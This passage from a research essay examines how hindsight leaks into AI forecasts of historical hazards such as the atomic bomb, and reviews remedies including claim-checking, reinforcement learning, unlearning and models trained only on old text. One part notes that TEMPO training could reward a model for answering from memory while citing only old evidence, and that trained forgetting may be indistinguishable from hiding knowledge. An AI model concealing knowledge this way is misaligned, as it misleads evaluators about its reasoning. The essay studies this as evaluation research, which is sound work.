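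They set two conditions for masking to work. Once the names are gone, later knowledge must make no difference to the answer, and the model must still do better than chance. If it does no better than chance, the masking may simply have removed information it needed. The first condition is hard to establish, because a model that can't name the company may still recognise the industry and the year.

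*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small version of this experiment on scientific discoveries. A model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two rival accounts was the "reinterpretation", meaning the one that changed how scientists described the evidence. Guessing would have scored 50%. The experiment used three historical episodes and two constructed ones, with twelve repeats each. The model was given each episode with its original names, with the names replaced, and with the names replaced and the statistics withheld.

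| Episode | Names given | Names removed | Names and statistics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

According to the paper, the model behaved on these episodes as though it was recalling rather than judging. The relativity results fit that reading, as accuracy stayed at 100% without the names because the formula was recognisable from its algebra.

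Recall explains the results on the constructed episodes less well. These episodes had no history for the model to recall, yet its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25% when the names were removed. The names may have carried meaning that the model needed in order to judge, in which case removing them took away more than hindsight. Although the experiment had 60 trials, it covered only five episodes and one fairly small model, and the paper makes no claim beyond those.

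### Hints in the question and the search results

Even a model with no knowledge of later events could infer the answer from the question itself, a problem called logical leakage. Paleka and colleagues found that the timing of the question revealed the answer for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another.

Questions written after the event can also be so specific that it's hard to imagine anyone asking them beforehand. One test set, built from news reports, included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judged that more than 90% of the set was too specific, although its makers had added altered questions with the opposite answer. The question "Will this refrigerant damage the ozone layer?" would have the same flaw if a tester put it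 to a forecaster in 1930.

Search results can also reveal later events, even with a date filter. Website owners update old pages without changing the date, and newer material appears in sidebars and comments. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result, dated January 14, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

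Other leaks are harder to filter because every document is old and correctly dated. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only with COVID-19. They suspect that today's search engines rank old pages partly by what later proved important. A forecaster who used such an engine to search for 2018 pages on virology would get a strong hint about where to look. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a simple search that only matches words, or one built on older language models, though either may find fewer useful documents.

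Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much later information can leak through date-filtered search. They used 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs of all three models they tested, so the models couldn't have remembered the outcomes. Without search, less than 1% of the reasoning behind the forecasts, weighted by its influence, depended on information from after the forecast date. With date-filtered search, 16.7% to 18.5% did.

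### Asking about uranium in 1934

A tester might set the date to 1934 and ask a modern model whether research on uranium could lead to a weapon. Even if the question left out the word "weapon", the choice of element would be a strong hint. Suppose one line of research in 200 leads to large-scale harm, and testers are fifty times as likely to ask about a harmful line as about a harmless one. A forecaster who knows these figures but no physics should raise the probability of harm from 0.5% to about 20% when asked about a line. Asking about dozens of elements would remove this hint, but the word "uranium" is still enough for a modern model to recall what happened after 1934.

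A tester might disguise uranium by calling it "element X". But to say anything about its dangers, the forecaster needs to know that it is radioactive, that it is the heaviest element known, and that physicists are bombarding it with neutrons. Anyone who has taken school chemistry would recognise uranium from that description, as the model recognised relativity from a formula. If the tester removes those facts as well, the forecaster has nothing to base a forecast on. There may be no description that is specific enough to reason from but too vague to recognise.

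### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

Zhang and colleagues propose TimeSPEC, a system that leaves the model's memory intact but tries to keep it out of the forecast. The model searches for documents from before the cutoff and drafts a forecast with reasons. A second step splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each first became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which is checked the same way. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed.

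Their measure of leakage gives more weight to claims that affect the forecast more. They estimate each claim's influence by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the forecast's score when the claim is added to different combinations of the others. The leakage rate is the total influence of the leaked claims, ignoring signs, divided by the total for all claims. If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first is leaked, the rate is 60%.

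On 1,942 questions that the models could have remembered, date-filtered search without checking had leakage rates of 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7% for the three models. TimeSPEC reduced these to 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%, and the average Brier score got worse by at most 0.015.

In a harder test, closer to a catastrophe forecast, the model had to rank five companies by their share returns over the six months from December 2019. It was supposed to use only information from up to December 1, before the public knew about COVID-19. A random ranking would score about 0.5. With only an instruction about the date, the model scored 0.704 and had a leakage rate of 26%. TimeSPEC lowered the score to 0.613 and the leakage rate to 12.2%. Zhang and colleagues describe the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. That description seems generous, because about an eighth of the influential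 reasoning was still leaked.

Two problems would remain even at 0%. The model used in the final step has still read about the outcome, and it decides how much weight to give each approved claim. The model may also have chosen the claims with hindsight. Every claim in a case for the atomic bomb could pass because physicists had published it by early 1939, even if the model selected those claims from thousands of others because it had information about which ones mattered. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

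### Rewarding the model for respecting dates

In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to train a model to use only evidence from before the cutoff. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Each answer must list its evidence with dates. The model writes a group of answers to every question, and if any of them cites something from after the cutoff, the whole group is scored only on leakage. Each answer's reward is then e^(−0.5*n*), where *n* is its number of leaked claims, which gives 1 for no leaks, 0.61 for one, and 0.37 for two. Accuracy counts only when every answer in the group is clean. If each answer has a 10% chance of leaking, about 43% of groups of eight will be clean. As leaks become rarer, training automatically shifts towards accuracy.

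TEMPO was tested with two models on stock rankings, athletes' salaries and court decisions. The proportion of claims that cited later information fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

But this measure counts only the claims that the model writes down. Once the written evidence is clean, training rewards the model for being right about events it may remember. The model can earn that reward by reasoning better from old evidence, or by answering from memory and then citing old evidence for the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out more generally that when a model is trained to forget, real forgetting looks the same as learning to hide the knowledge unless someone examines what changed inside the model.

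The results can't rule out hidden memory. After TEMPO training, the newer of the two models scored 0.630 on share rankings from the start of the pandemic. Before training, it scored 0.497, no better than chance, on share rankings from after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie take the gap as confirmation that the trained model was making genuine predictions from valid evidence, but hidden memory would produce the same gap. The comparison isn't exact, since training may have improved the model and the later shares may have been harder to rank, but it gives a tester little reason to trust the higher score.

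### Correcting the score instead

A tester could also accept that a model has hindsight and try to subtract its effect, most obviously by comparing scores on questions from before and after the cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* makes this comparison for nine models, which were told to ignore later events on every one of 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

Zhang and Stadie show that the comparison can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so that none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, with gaps in their Brier scores of up to 0.061. Models have legitimate knowledge of the months before their cutoff, and it goes out of date. A simple comparison mixes up this "recency" with leakage. (It couldn't plausibly account for GPT-4o's fall from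 98% to 40%.)

To separate leakage from recency, Zhang and Stadie need a reference from outside the test, such as a control model that hasn't seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the main model's Brier score is 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on questions from after it, while the control's scores are 0.15 and 0.18. The control's scores differ by 0.03, which is the effect of recency. The main model's scores differ by 0.08, so leakage accounts for the other 0.05, and the main model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.15. This assumes that recency affects both models equally. When Zhang and Stadie used a much weaker control, the estimated leakage went up.

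The other way to detect leakage is to compare a model's errors before and after its training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in errors there indicates leakage. Zhang and Stadie validated their methods by training two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The methods detected the planted leak. Of the current models they tested, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a clear jump.

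Their analysis also suggests why leakage is a particular problem when testing forecasts of hazards. Suppose leakage moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its original value to the truth. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the original error, so the Brier score falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). If a forecaster in 1934 would have put the chance of an atomic bomb at 2%, the score without leakage is 0.98² = 0.96. Leakage that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 51%, lowers the score to 0.24, which removes three quarters of the penalty. The more surprising the event, the more leakage can lower the score, and people most want to test forecasters on surprising disasters.

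Neither correction works for events as early as 1945. The jump measures leakage at the cutoff, which for today's models is about eighty years too late. Estimating leakage further back requires assuming that the trend in leakage-free scores after the cutoff would extend backwards, and Zhang and Stadie found that this assumption failed on their data about programming problems. The other method needs a control model that has never read about Hiroshima but whose performance changes over time like a modern model's. Researchers who had such a model could test it directly if it were capable enough. Both corrections also apply to averages over hundreds of questions, so they can't convert a modern model's 90% for the atomic bomb into the probability it would have given in 1938.

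### Removing the knowledge altogether

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes deleting a scientific result from a model and then asking the model to find it again. Developers already use "unlearning", extra training meant to remove particular knowledge, for private data and dangerous instructions. Yang would remove the result along with every paraphrase of it, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any chain of facts from which the model could piece it together. The model would then have to derive the result from a set of permitted starting points. Yang reports no experiment, but suggests beginning with theorems and algorithms because a computer can check the answer.

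Unlearning would be difficult for a case like Hiroshima. To remove the bomb, the developer would also have to remove the Cold War, arms-control treaties, nuclear power stations and much film and fiction, since a model could infer the bomb from any of them. The developer would also have to keep the physics of 1938 while removing the physics of 1940, although modern textbooks teach them together. Zhang and Stadie object that there is no fixed list of things to forget, because a fact that is forbidden for one cutoff date is legitimate evidence for a later one. Moving the cutoff year by year would therefore require a new round of unlearning each time.

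The result would also be hard to interpret. A model that foresaw the bomb might have retained some knowledge of it through the unlearning, and Yang cites evidence that a little further training or prompting can bring back supposedly forgotten material. If the model missed the bomb, the unlearning might have damaged the physics it needed. A computer can't settle the question by checking the forecast, as it could with a proof.

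Yang would look inside the model for traces of the deleted knowledge. This is the only approach that the argument about non-identification does not rule out, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues restrict their claim about forgetting to cases where nobody can verify what happened inside the model. But finding a trace is much more conclusive than failing to find one. For an event as widely discussed as Hiroshima, a tester would need very good evidence that no trace was left.

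### What could still work for Hiroshima

None of these remedies lets testers confirm that a modern model's probability for the atomic bomb is the one it would have given without hindsight. Choosing less famous disasters would make the model less likely to recall the outcome, but would introduce another clue. A model trained on accounts of most major twentieth-century disasters can treat an unfamiliar line of research as harmless simply because its training text mentions no harm from it. It could then score well on the control cases without understanding any of them.

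A modern model could still help with retrodiction, which means deriving the outcome from evidence dated before it. The tester would let the model use all its hindsight to build the best argument for a bomb from papers published by a given date. Claim-by-claim checking suits this task because it no longer matters how the model found the argument. Physicists could check whether each step follows, and historians whether each source was available. A sound argument would show that the danger could have been derived from the literature at that date. It wouldn't show that any forecaster, human or machine, would have found the argument among all the others or given it a high probability.

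The tester could also change the facts. One set of papers from early 1939 might report that each splitting uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons, enough to keep a chain reaction going. An altered set might report an average of one neutron for every two splits, so the reaction would die out. If the model gives the same probability of a weapon for both sets, it is probably recalling what happened. If the probability drops sharply for the altered set, the model is at least responding to the evidence, which would be useful to know about a system meant to judge new experiments. However, this tests only the danger question.

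## Whether models trained only on old text are clean and capable enough

If a modern model can't reliably set hindsight aside, testers could use a vintage model, which is trained only on old text. A model trained on text from before Hiroshima, for example, should contain no information about the bombing. In practice, some later text gets into the training data, and vintage models are much weaker than the models people now use. Making them more capable can also add hindsight, because the easiest ways to do it involve modern text or modern models.

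### How developers build one

Levine and colleagues trained their model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because most later works are still in copyright in the United States.

*A Language Model from 1913*, by Xiaoxi Luo and colleagues, describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens, and nearly 98% of them come from books in Harvard's library. Those books include works of science, but the only source made up of scientific papers, the publications of the Royal Society, supplies 0.13% of the text. A model could therefore be trained on a large corpus that contains few of the papers a hazard forecaster would need.

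Almost all of this text was originally on paper, so software has to turn scanned pages into characters. The most accurate systems use modern AI models, but Levine and colleagues found that these sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. They instead used older software, which makes more mistakes. Its version of a page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* is full of stray symbols and broken words.

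Developers then try to remove anything written after the cutoff. A book that a library dates to before the cutoff may still contain a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to discard documents containing short runs of words that don't belong in the period. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits.

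Even the tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces for the model, can leak information from after the cutoff. Developers build its list of pieces from sequences that are common in a sample of text. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, warn that a tokenizer built from later text uses fewer pieces for terms that weren't yet common at the cutoff. A modern tokenizer might store "plutonium" as a single piece, for example. This gives the model little information, because a model that never encounters the piece in training learns nothing about its meaning. The leak is also easy to avoid. Gebhart and Funk build a new tokenizer for every yearly cutoff, and Luo and colleagues built theirs from their own historical corpus.

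At this point the model can only continue a text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on examples of questions and answers, a step called instruction tuning. They usually generate those examples with modern models, which would introduce modern knowledge into the training data.

Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to produce the kind of answer Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and a larger Claude model.

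Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule, which required every answer in their examples to use only words from a passage in the old corpus, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked those questions for knowledge newer than the corpus. The team then trained a copy of TypewriterLM to write questions, which produced another 287,860 examples after a modern model filtered out the incoherent ones. Modern models therefore affected which questions were kept, but they wrote none of the answers.

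### Later text that got through

Despite the filtering, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of the New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues report that the released version also has some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This leak is especially serious for a test on fission, because an account of how the war ended is likely to mention the atomic bomb.

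TypewriterLM gave the year of Czechoslovakia's founding as 1918, five years after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced this to the way libraries date serials. A library may record a journal under the year it began, so a volume from decades later passes the date filter. The source was probably *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from text in a House of Representatives journal that began in 1789.

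This error is a particular problem for hazard forecasting because scientific journals and government reports are mostly serials. Keeping all serials would let decades of later science into the training data, but removing them all would also remove the papers the forecaster needs. Developers can fix this by dating each volume separately, which is laborious but straightforward.

The modern judges used in training are harder to deal with. Levine and colleagues mention that an earlier version of talkie answered in listicles after this training, so the judge's preferences clearly affected the model. Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, and probably had little chance to reveal a later invention. But a judge could reward answers that sound wary about radiation or pesticides because wariness sounds sensible today. The model would then give more warnings without having learned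 any later facts, and searching the corpus would not reveal the cause.

Control cases would partly expose that kind of bias, but they would help less if the judge had raised the model's hazard forecasts only for the things that turned out badly.

### Looking for leaks in the finished model

Developers use two main tests. One measures surprisal, which is how improbable a text is according to the model. If the model gives a text probability *p*, the surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. Dividing this by the text's length in bytes makes long and short texts comparable. A model trained on nothing about the years after its cutoff should assign higher surprisal to descriptions of those years.

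Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM's average surprisal was 1.24 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Over a 100-byte description, the difference is about 37 bits, which makes the later description roughly a hundred billion times less probable. But the averages can't rule out a leak about one important event, and some of the surprisal is due to unfamiliar words.

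The other test asks the model to recall each event and say when it happened. Luo and colleagues used the 1,744 events that a modern Google model could recall correctly, and the same model graded the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the extra information.

| Tuned model | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, relaxed | Later events recalled, strict | Later events recalled, relaxed |
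|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low rates for later events are less reassuring when compared with the rates for earlier events. TypewriterLM recalled few of the events that its training text was supposed to cover, so the text might also cover many later events that it failed to recall. If leaked events were as easy to recall as legitimate ones, dividing the later rate by the earlier rate would estimate the share of later events that had leaked. On the relaxed standard, this gives about 2% for talkie and 3% for TypewriterLM. The true figures could be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one or two documents and so be harder to recall, or lower, because some of the answers may be lucky guesses.

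Recall also depends on how well the model answers questions. Before instruction tuning, talkie recalled only 2.9% of events from before its cutoff on the strict standard, though its training corpus presumably covered the others. An untuned model's failure to recall events from after its cutoff is therefore weak evidence that its corpus is clean.

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how much these tests can miss. Liu wanted a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, but the available collections don't give publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also a dynasty's name. The resulting corpus contained thousands of references to reigns after 1840, but so little text from the two centuries before 1840 that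 Liu considers it in effect a corpus ending in 1644.

Only one of Liu's tests of the model detected the late material. Liu prompted the model with the names of the Qing emperors' reigns in order, ending with the one current in 1840. The model's top prediction for the next character was the first character in the name of the following reign, which began in 1851. After Liu re-dated the books and retrained the model, that character fell to 203rd place.

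Someone preparing a test on fission could borrow the idea by giving the model the elements in order, ending with thorium, protactinium and uranium, and measuring how much probability it puts on "neptunium" as the next word. Physicists didn't identify neptunium until 1940, so a high probability from a model with a 1939 cutoff would be a warning sign that later text had leaked into its training data. A low probability would be weaker evidence that the data was clean, since a few leaked documents about the bomb might not contain such a list.

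Even the repaired corpus wasn't clean. Liu searched it for signs of later text other than those the cleaning rules had used, and found at least four books that were probably too recent and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests of the model would have revealed them. If developers search only for words that the filter removed, the corpus will look clean even when it isn't, so someone else should choose the words for the final check.

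### Cutoffs that fade in

A cutoff date suggests that the model has read everything up to that date and nothing after it. Liu checked this with a history that describes the Qing dynasty year by year and was compiled long after 1840. For each decade, Liu divided the vintage model's surprisal by a modern model's, so that any general difficulty in the text would affect both.

The ratio was 0.88 for the 1770s and 0.95 for the 1790s. It then rose to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.10 for the 1830s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s, with no jump at 1840. The rise began before then because the court chronicles that make up most of the late part of the corpus end in 1820, and the chronicle for the next reign wasn't compiled until 1856.

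To check this explanation, Liu trained smaller models, one on the same text as the main model and another on that text plus 2.7% more, mostly later court records. Their surprise was almost equal for every decade up to the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin. The extra text removed about half of the excess surprise after 1840. The test therefore measures how well the corpus covers each period, and it can't identify the exact year when the text stops.

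TypewriterLM and other English models show a similar pattern, with surprisal starting to rise shortly before the cutoff. This may be partly because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. In 1939, a physicist could read the papers of 1938 and discuss them with colleagues. A model with a 1939 cutoff gets the same papers but very little of the later commentary showing which ones mattered. Its knowledge is therefore thinnest for the last few years before the cutoff, which are the most important years in a fast-moving field.

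This affects the curve of probability against date described earlier. If a model with a 1939 cutoff doesn't give a warning, the reason may be that its knowledge stops several years before that. The tester should ask it about undisputed results from 1938 before concluding that the evidence available in 1939 didn't support a warning.

### What the cutoff costs

Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a "modern twin", a model of the same design that they trained on web text with the same amount of computing. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and tasks with numbers, but talkie did worse on average and was clearly weaker on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

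Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest is due to bad transcription and a different mix of subjects. For a given amount of computing, models trained on text from conventional recognition software achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. The team is building its own recognition software, which should make fewer errors without adding modern facts, so the performance lost to bad transcription may shrink.

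Public benchmarks give a rough idea of how capable these models are. ARC is a set of multiple-choice questions from school science tests, with an easy part and a harder "challenge" part. HellaSwag asks which ending of an everyday scene makes sense. Guessing would score about 25% on each. Luo and colleagues tested the vintage models before instruction tuning, alongside GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

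| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC easy | ARC challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

On the harder science questions, TypewriterLM did barely better than guessing, and GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. Even talkie scored far below a modern model with less than a third of its parameters. These are questions for schoolchildren, whereas professional physicists found it hard to work out from scattered papers that a new reaction could power a bomb.

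Vintage models score lower than modern ones partly because the tests are written in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday HellaSwag scenes in the English of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. The modern model was still well ahead, but testers should question a vintage model in the language of its period.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test for this purpose. Its 866 questions are based on English texts from 1831 to 1930, including textbooks, diaries, trial records and novels. Each answer must fit a particular time and writer, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s.

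The results depend on how the models have to answer. When the researchers measured the probability each model gave to a real historical answer and to some false ones, talkie had the best Brier score, 0.157. Its modern twin scored 0.163, and a modern model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.161. When the models had to write their own answers, the vintage ones were not competitive with commercial models.

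A tester may learn more from the probabilities inside a model trained only on old text than from the prose it writes. For example, the tester could describe several possible consequences of a discovery in the style of a 1930 journal and measure the probability the model assigns to each description. These probabilities would reflect what an author of the time was likely to write, not what was likely to happen, and authors often leave out dangers that they consider possible but embarrassing to predict. The tester would therefore have to check on many control cases whether the probabilities correspond to real outcomes at all.

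Instruction tuning raised talkie's recall of historical events more than tenfold, but in *Chronologic* it lowered talkie's accuracy on knowledge and inference questions from 44% to 25% when the researchers scored the model by probabilities. Anyone using talkie to forecast hazards should test it with and without instruction tuning and report both results.

### What GPT-1900 adds

Michael Hla's GPT-1900, which produced the flashes of insight on physics problems mentioned earlier, is the vintage model that comes closest to an actual test of discovery. According to its name on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it was trained on 22 billion tokens of text, less than a tenth as many as talkie.

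Luo and colleagues report two results that make those flashes harder to interpret. One is that the score on the harder science questions was no better than guessing. A model at that level will produce many wrong statements about physics, and a reader who already knows the right answer can easily pick out the few that resemble it. A correct answer counts as evidence only if it comes up more often than equally fluent wrong ones, and the graders should judge the answers without knowing which came from a model that had the relevant evidence.

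The other problem is that GPT-1900's instruction tuning used answers that a modern language model had written without restrictions. Even if the original training text ends before 1900, the tuned model has also learned from the output of a model trained on text that covers Einstein's work. This doesn't show that the insights came from the tuning, and the answers may have contained no later physics. A tester could check by tuning a copy of the untuned model under Luo's restriction to old vocabulary and giving it the same problems. If the insights disappeared, the modern answers would be their likely source, unless the second copy was also worse at answering questions in general.

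Hla has also released *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size with a slightly later cutoff. Its Hugging Face page says it was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. The training data includes text about Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but nothing about special relativity. Comparing the two models on the same problem would help show whether five more years of physics bring a model closer to the discovery. But the later model was trained on nearly twice as much text, so it might do better at everything, and a tester would also need some questions on which the extra years shouldn't help.

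### Which cases the available cutoffs allow

For fission, the most promising models are the Ranke-4B family, from a team based partly at the University of Zurich. daily.dev lists models with 4 billion parameters, trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, so the 1933 and 1939 models fall on either side of it. The 1946 model would be a useful check because its training text covers Hiroshima. If it doesn't give a high probability of a weapon, either the question is badly worded or the model is too weak to answer it, and the other models' answers aren't worth interpreting.

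Most of the physics that led to fission appeared in the gap between the 1933 and 1939 cutoffs, so the family can't show when in those six years a warning became possible. The last model's exact cutoff also matters, because text ending at the start of 1939 would contain almost nothing on fission, while text running to the end of the year would include a year of papers and newspaper speculation about atomic energy.

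The Zurich team has promised to release its data and models under controlled access, but Luo and colleagues didn't include Ranke-4B among the vintage models they tested. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* mentions uses for such models, including forecasting elections and reconstructing what people believed in the past.

Talkie's cutoff is too early for fission and two years too early for the neutron. The cutoff falls in the year chemists announced the first CFC refrigerants, so the model's answers could reflect what people then expected of them. But the argument that CFCs would damage the ozone layer dates from 1974, and the early experiments with recombinant DNA are from the same decade. No suitable vintage model seems to exist for either. Luo and colleagues list families of models with yearly cutoffs, but one runs from 1900 to 1963 and the others begin in 2000 or later. The models in the early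 family have only 110 million parameters and produce numerical summaries of text for use by other programs, so they can't answer questions. Gebhart and Funk offer yearly models trained on scientific papers and patents, which are the right material, but their first cutoff is 2013.

Copyright explains much of this. In the United States, a paper from 1939 can stay in copyright until the end of 2034, and one from 1974 until the end of 2069. Many American works from before 1964 lost copyright early because nobody renewed it, but this exception doesn't cover papers from the 1970s. Publishers have already digitized many of the journals, so a developer with their permission could train the model. Sharing the text would be harder, and without it outsiders would have to take the cutoff on trust. The leaks found so far are a reason not to. Outsiders already have this problem with Talkie, because its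 training data hasn't been released.

Language is the other limit. Both talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English text, but the paper announcing fission was in German and important work on radioactivity appeared in French. English abstracting journals summarized some foreign papers, though a summary may omit the measurement a forecaster needs.

The only non-English vintage models in Liu's October 2026 survey of the field were small ones in Chinese and Japanese. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds a family of Polish models trained on text up to 1918. The largest has 349 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as talkie. The training corpus has no newspapers from Poland's main digital library because the library's server refused access to the transcriptions. A vintage model's training data can depend on accidents like this one, which are unrelated to what people of the time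 could read.

Larger models may help eventually. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, by the summer. It doesn't appear to have come out. *Time Machine Experiments*, from September 2026, still describes the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Levine and colleagues also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to match the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be a great improvement on current vintage models, but it would still be years behind the systems that people hope to use as hazard forecasters, and the supply of historical text is fixed.

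### When a weak model gives no warning

If talkie or one of its successors fails to foresee a danger, the danger may have been unforeseeable, or the model may not have been good enough. How much we learn from the failure depends on how often the model would foresee a danger that was foreseeable.

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a danger was foreseeable. A strong forecaster warns of 80% of foreseeable dangers and, by luck, 5% of unforeseeable ones. If it gives no warning, the probability that the danger was foreseeable falls to about 17%. A weak forecaster warns of 5% of foreseeable dangers and 2% of unforeseeable ones. If it gives no warning, the probability falls only to 49%, so we learn almost nothing from the test.

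A warning from a weak model would be more informative than one from a strong model if we could be sure that it didn't come from leaked text. But a small amount of leakage makes a weak model's warnings much harder to interpret. If a model would foresee a danger by reasoning in 3% of attempts, and leaked text supplies the answer in another 3%, half of its warnings come from leaks and are worthless. If a model would succeed by reasoning in 80% of attempts, the same amount of leakage would account for less than 4% of its warnings.

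The tester can at least check whether a model's failure to mention a hazard is informative by giving the model problems that people of its time could solve. *Chronologic* already uses exercises from old textbooks. For fission, the tester could ask the model to calculate the energy released in a known nuclear reaction, or to predict an experimental result published shortly before the cutoff and kept out of its training text. If the model fails these problems, we can't use it to judge whether the bomb was foreseeable. I expect every vintage model now available to fail them.

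### Ways to get more out of old text

One response is to supplement the old text with synthetic data, which is computer-generated training text. A program could produce arithmetic, geometry and logic problems that contain no historical information. Training on these as well might make a model reason better than any physicist of 1938 without giving it any later facts. The definition of foreseeability given earlier allows such a forecaster as long as the tester describes it. It is unknown how far the skill would carry over to physics.

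Having a modern model write more text in the style of the 1930s would be riskier, because the choice of topics could reflect hindsight even if every sentence was true at the time. Levine and colleagues hope to train vintage models with other vintage models as judges instead of a modern one, though the vintage judges would be less competent.

Forked training would save compute. A developer would train one large model on everything up to 1930, then continue training copies of it on text up to 1933, 1936 and 1939. If each extra period added 5% to the text, training four separate models would take a little over four times as much compute as training the first, while forking, with each period added in turn, would take about 1.15 times as much. The developer could use the saved compute for a bigger model or for more cutoffs between 1933 and 1939. Because the copies share their early training, differences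 between their forecasts would also be easier to attribute to the added years. But any leak in the shared training text would affect every copy, and forking doesn't create more text.

A tester can also include documents from the period in the question. This could make up for thin coverage of the last years before the cutoff, and translations could fill in the German and French papers. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) uses a related design. Its system generates research questions from a fixed body of papers, and the researchers score them by what the field did over the next five years. The system also looks for papers that conflict with each other. When a person reviewed its 16 leading candidates, only one was a real contradiction, so a system given the right papers may still draw the wrong conclusions from them.

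Current vintage models can't take in many documents at once. TypewriterLM can handle 8,192 tokens, enough for a few short papers, and GPT-1905 only 2,048. The tester would have to choose which papers to include, and choosing the ones that turned out to matter would reveal much of the answer. A fixed rule, such as including every physics paper from a given journal and month, would avoid this, but the model would have to read the papers in batches, and the two findings it needed to connect might never appear in the same batch.

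A vintage model could also rate the kind of argument described earlier, which a modern model builds with hindsight from papers of the time. The modern model would add several false arguments in the same style, and the vintage model would give a probability to each step. In *Chronologic*, vintage models were better at rating answers than at writing them, so this task suits them. If a model with a well-checked 1939 cutoff consistently gave higher probabilities to the true steps, that would be some evidence that they followed naturally from what people had already written. If it rated true and false steps about equally, the tester would again have to ask whether the model was too weak.

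## Fission weapons: what could be foreseen, and when

Vintage models are still too weak to test whether a bomb could have been foreseen from the physics of their day. But historians have worked out what physicists knew about atomic energy and when they published it, so we can estimate what an ideal reader could have inferred at each date. The question to forecast is whether a weapon powered by atomic nuclei will kill at least 10,000 people within thirty years.

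### Atomic bombs in print before 1930

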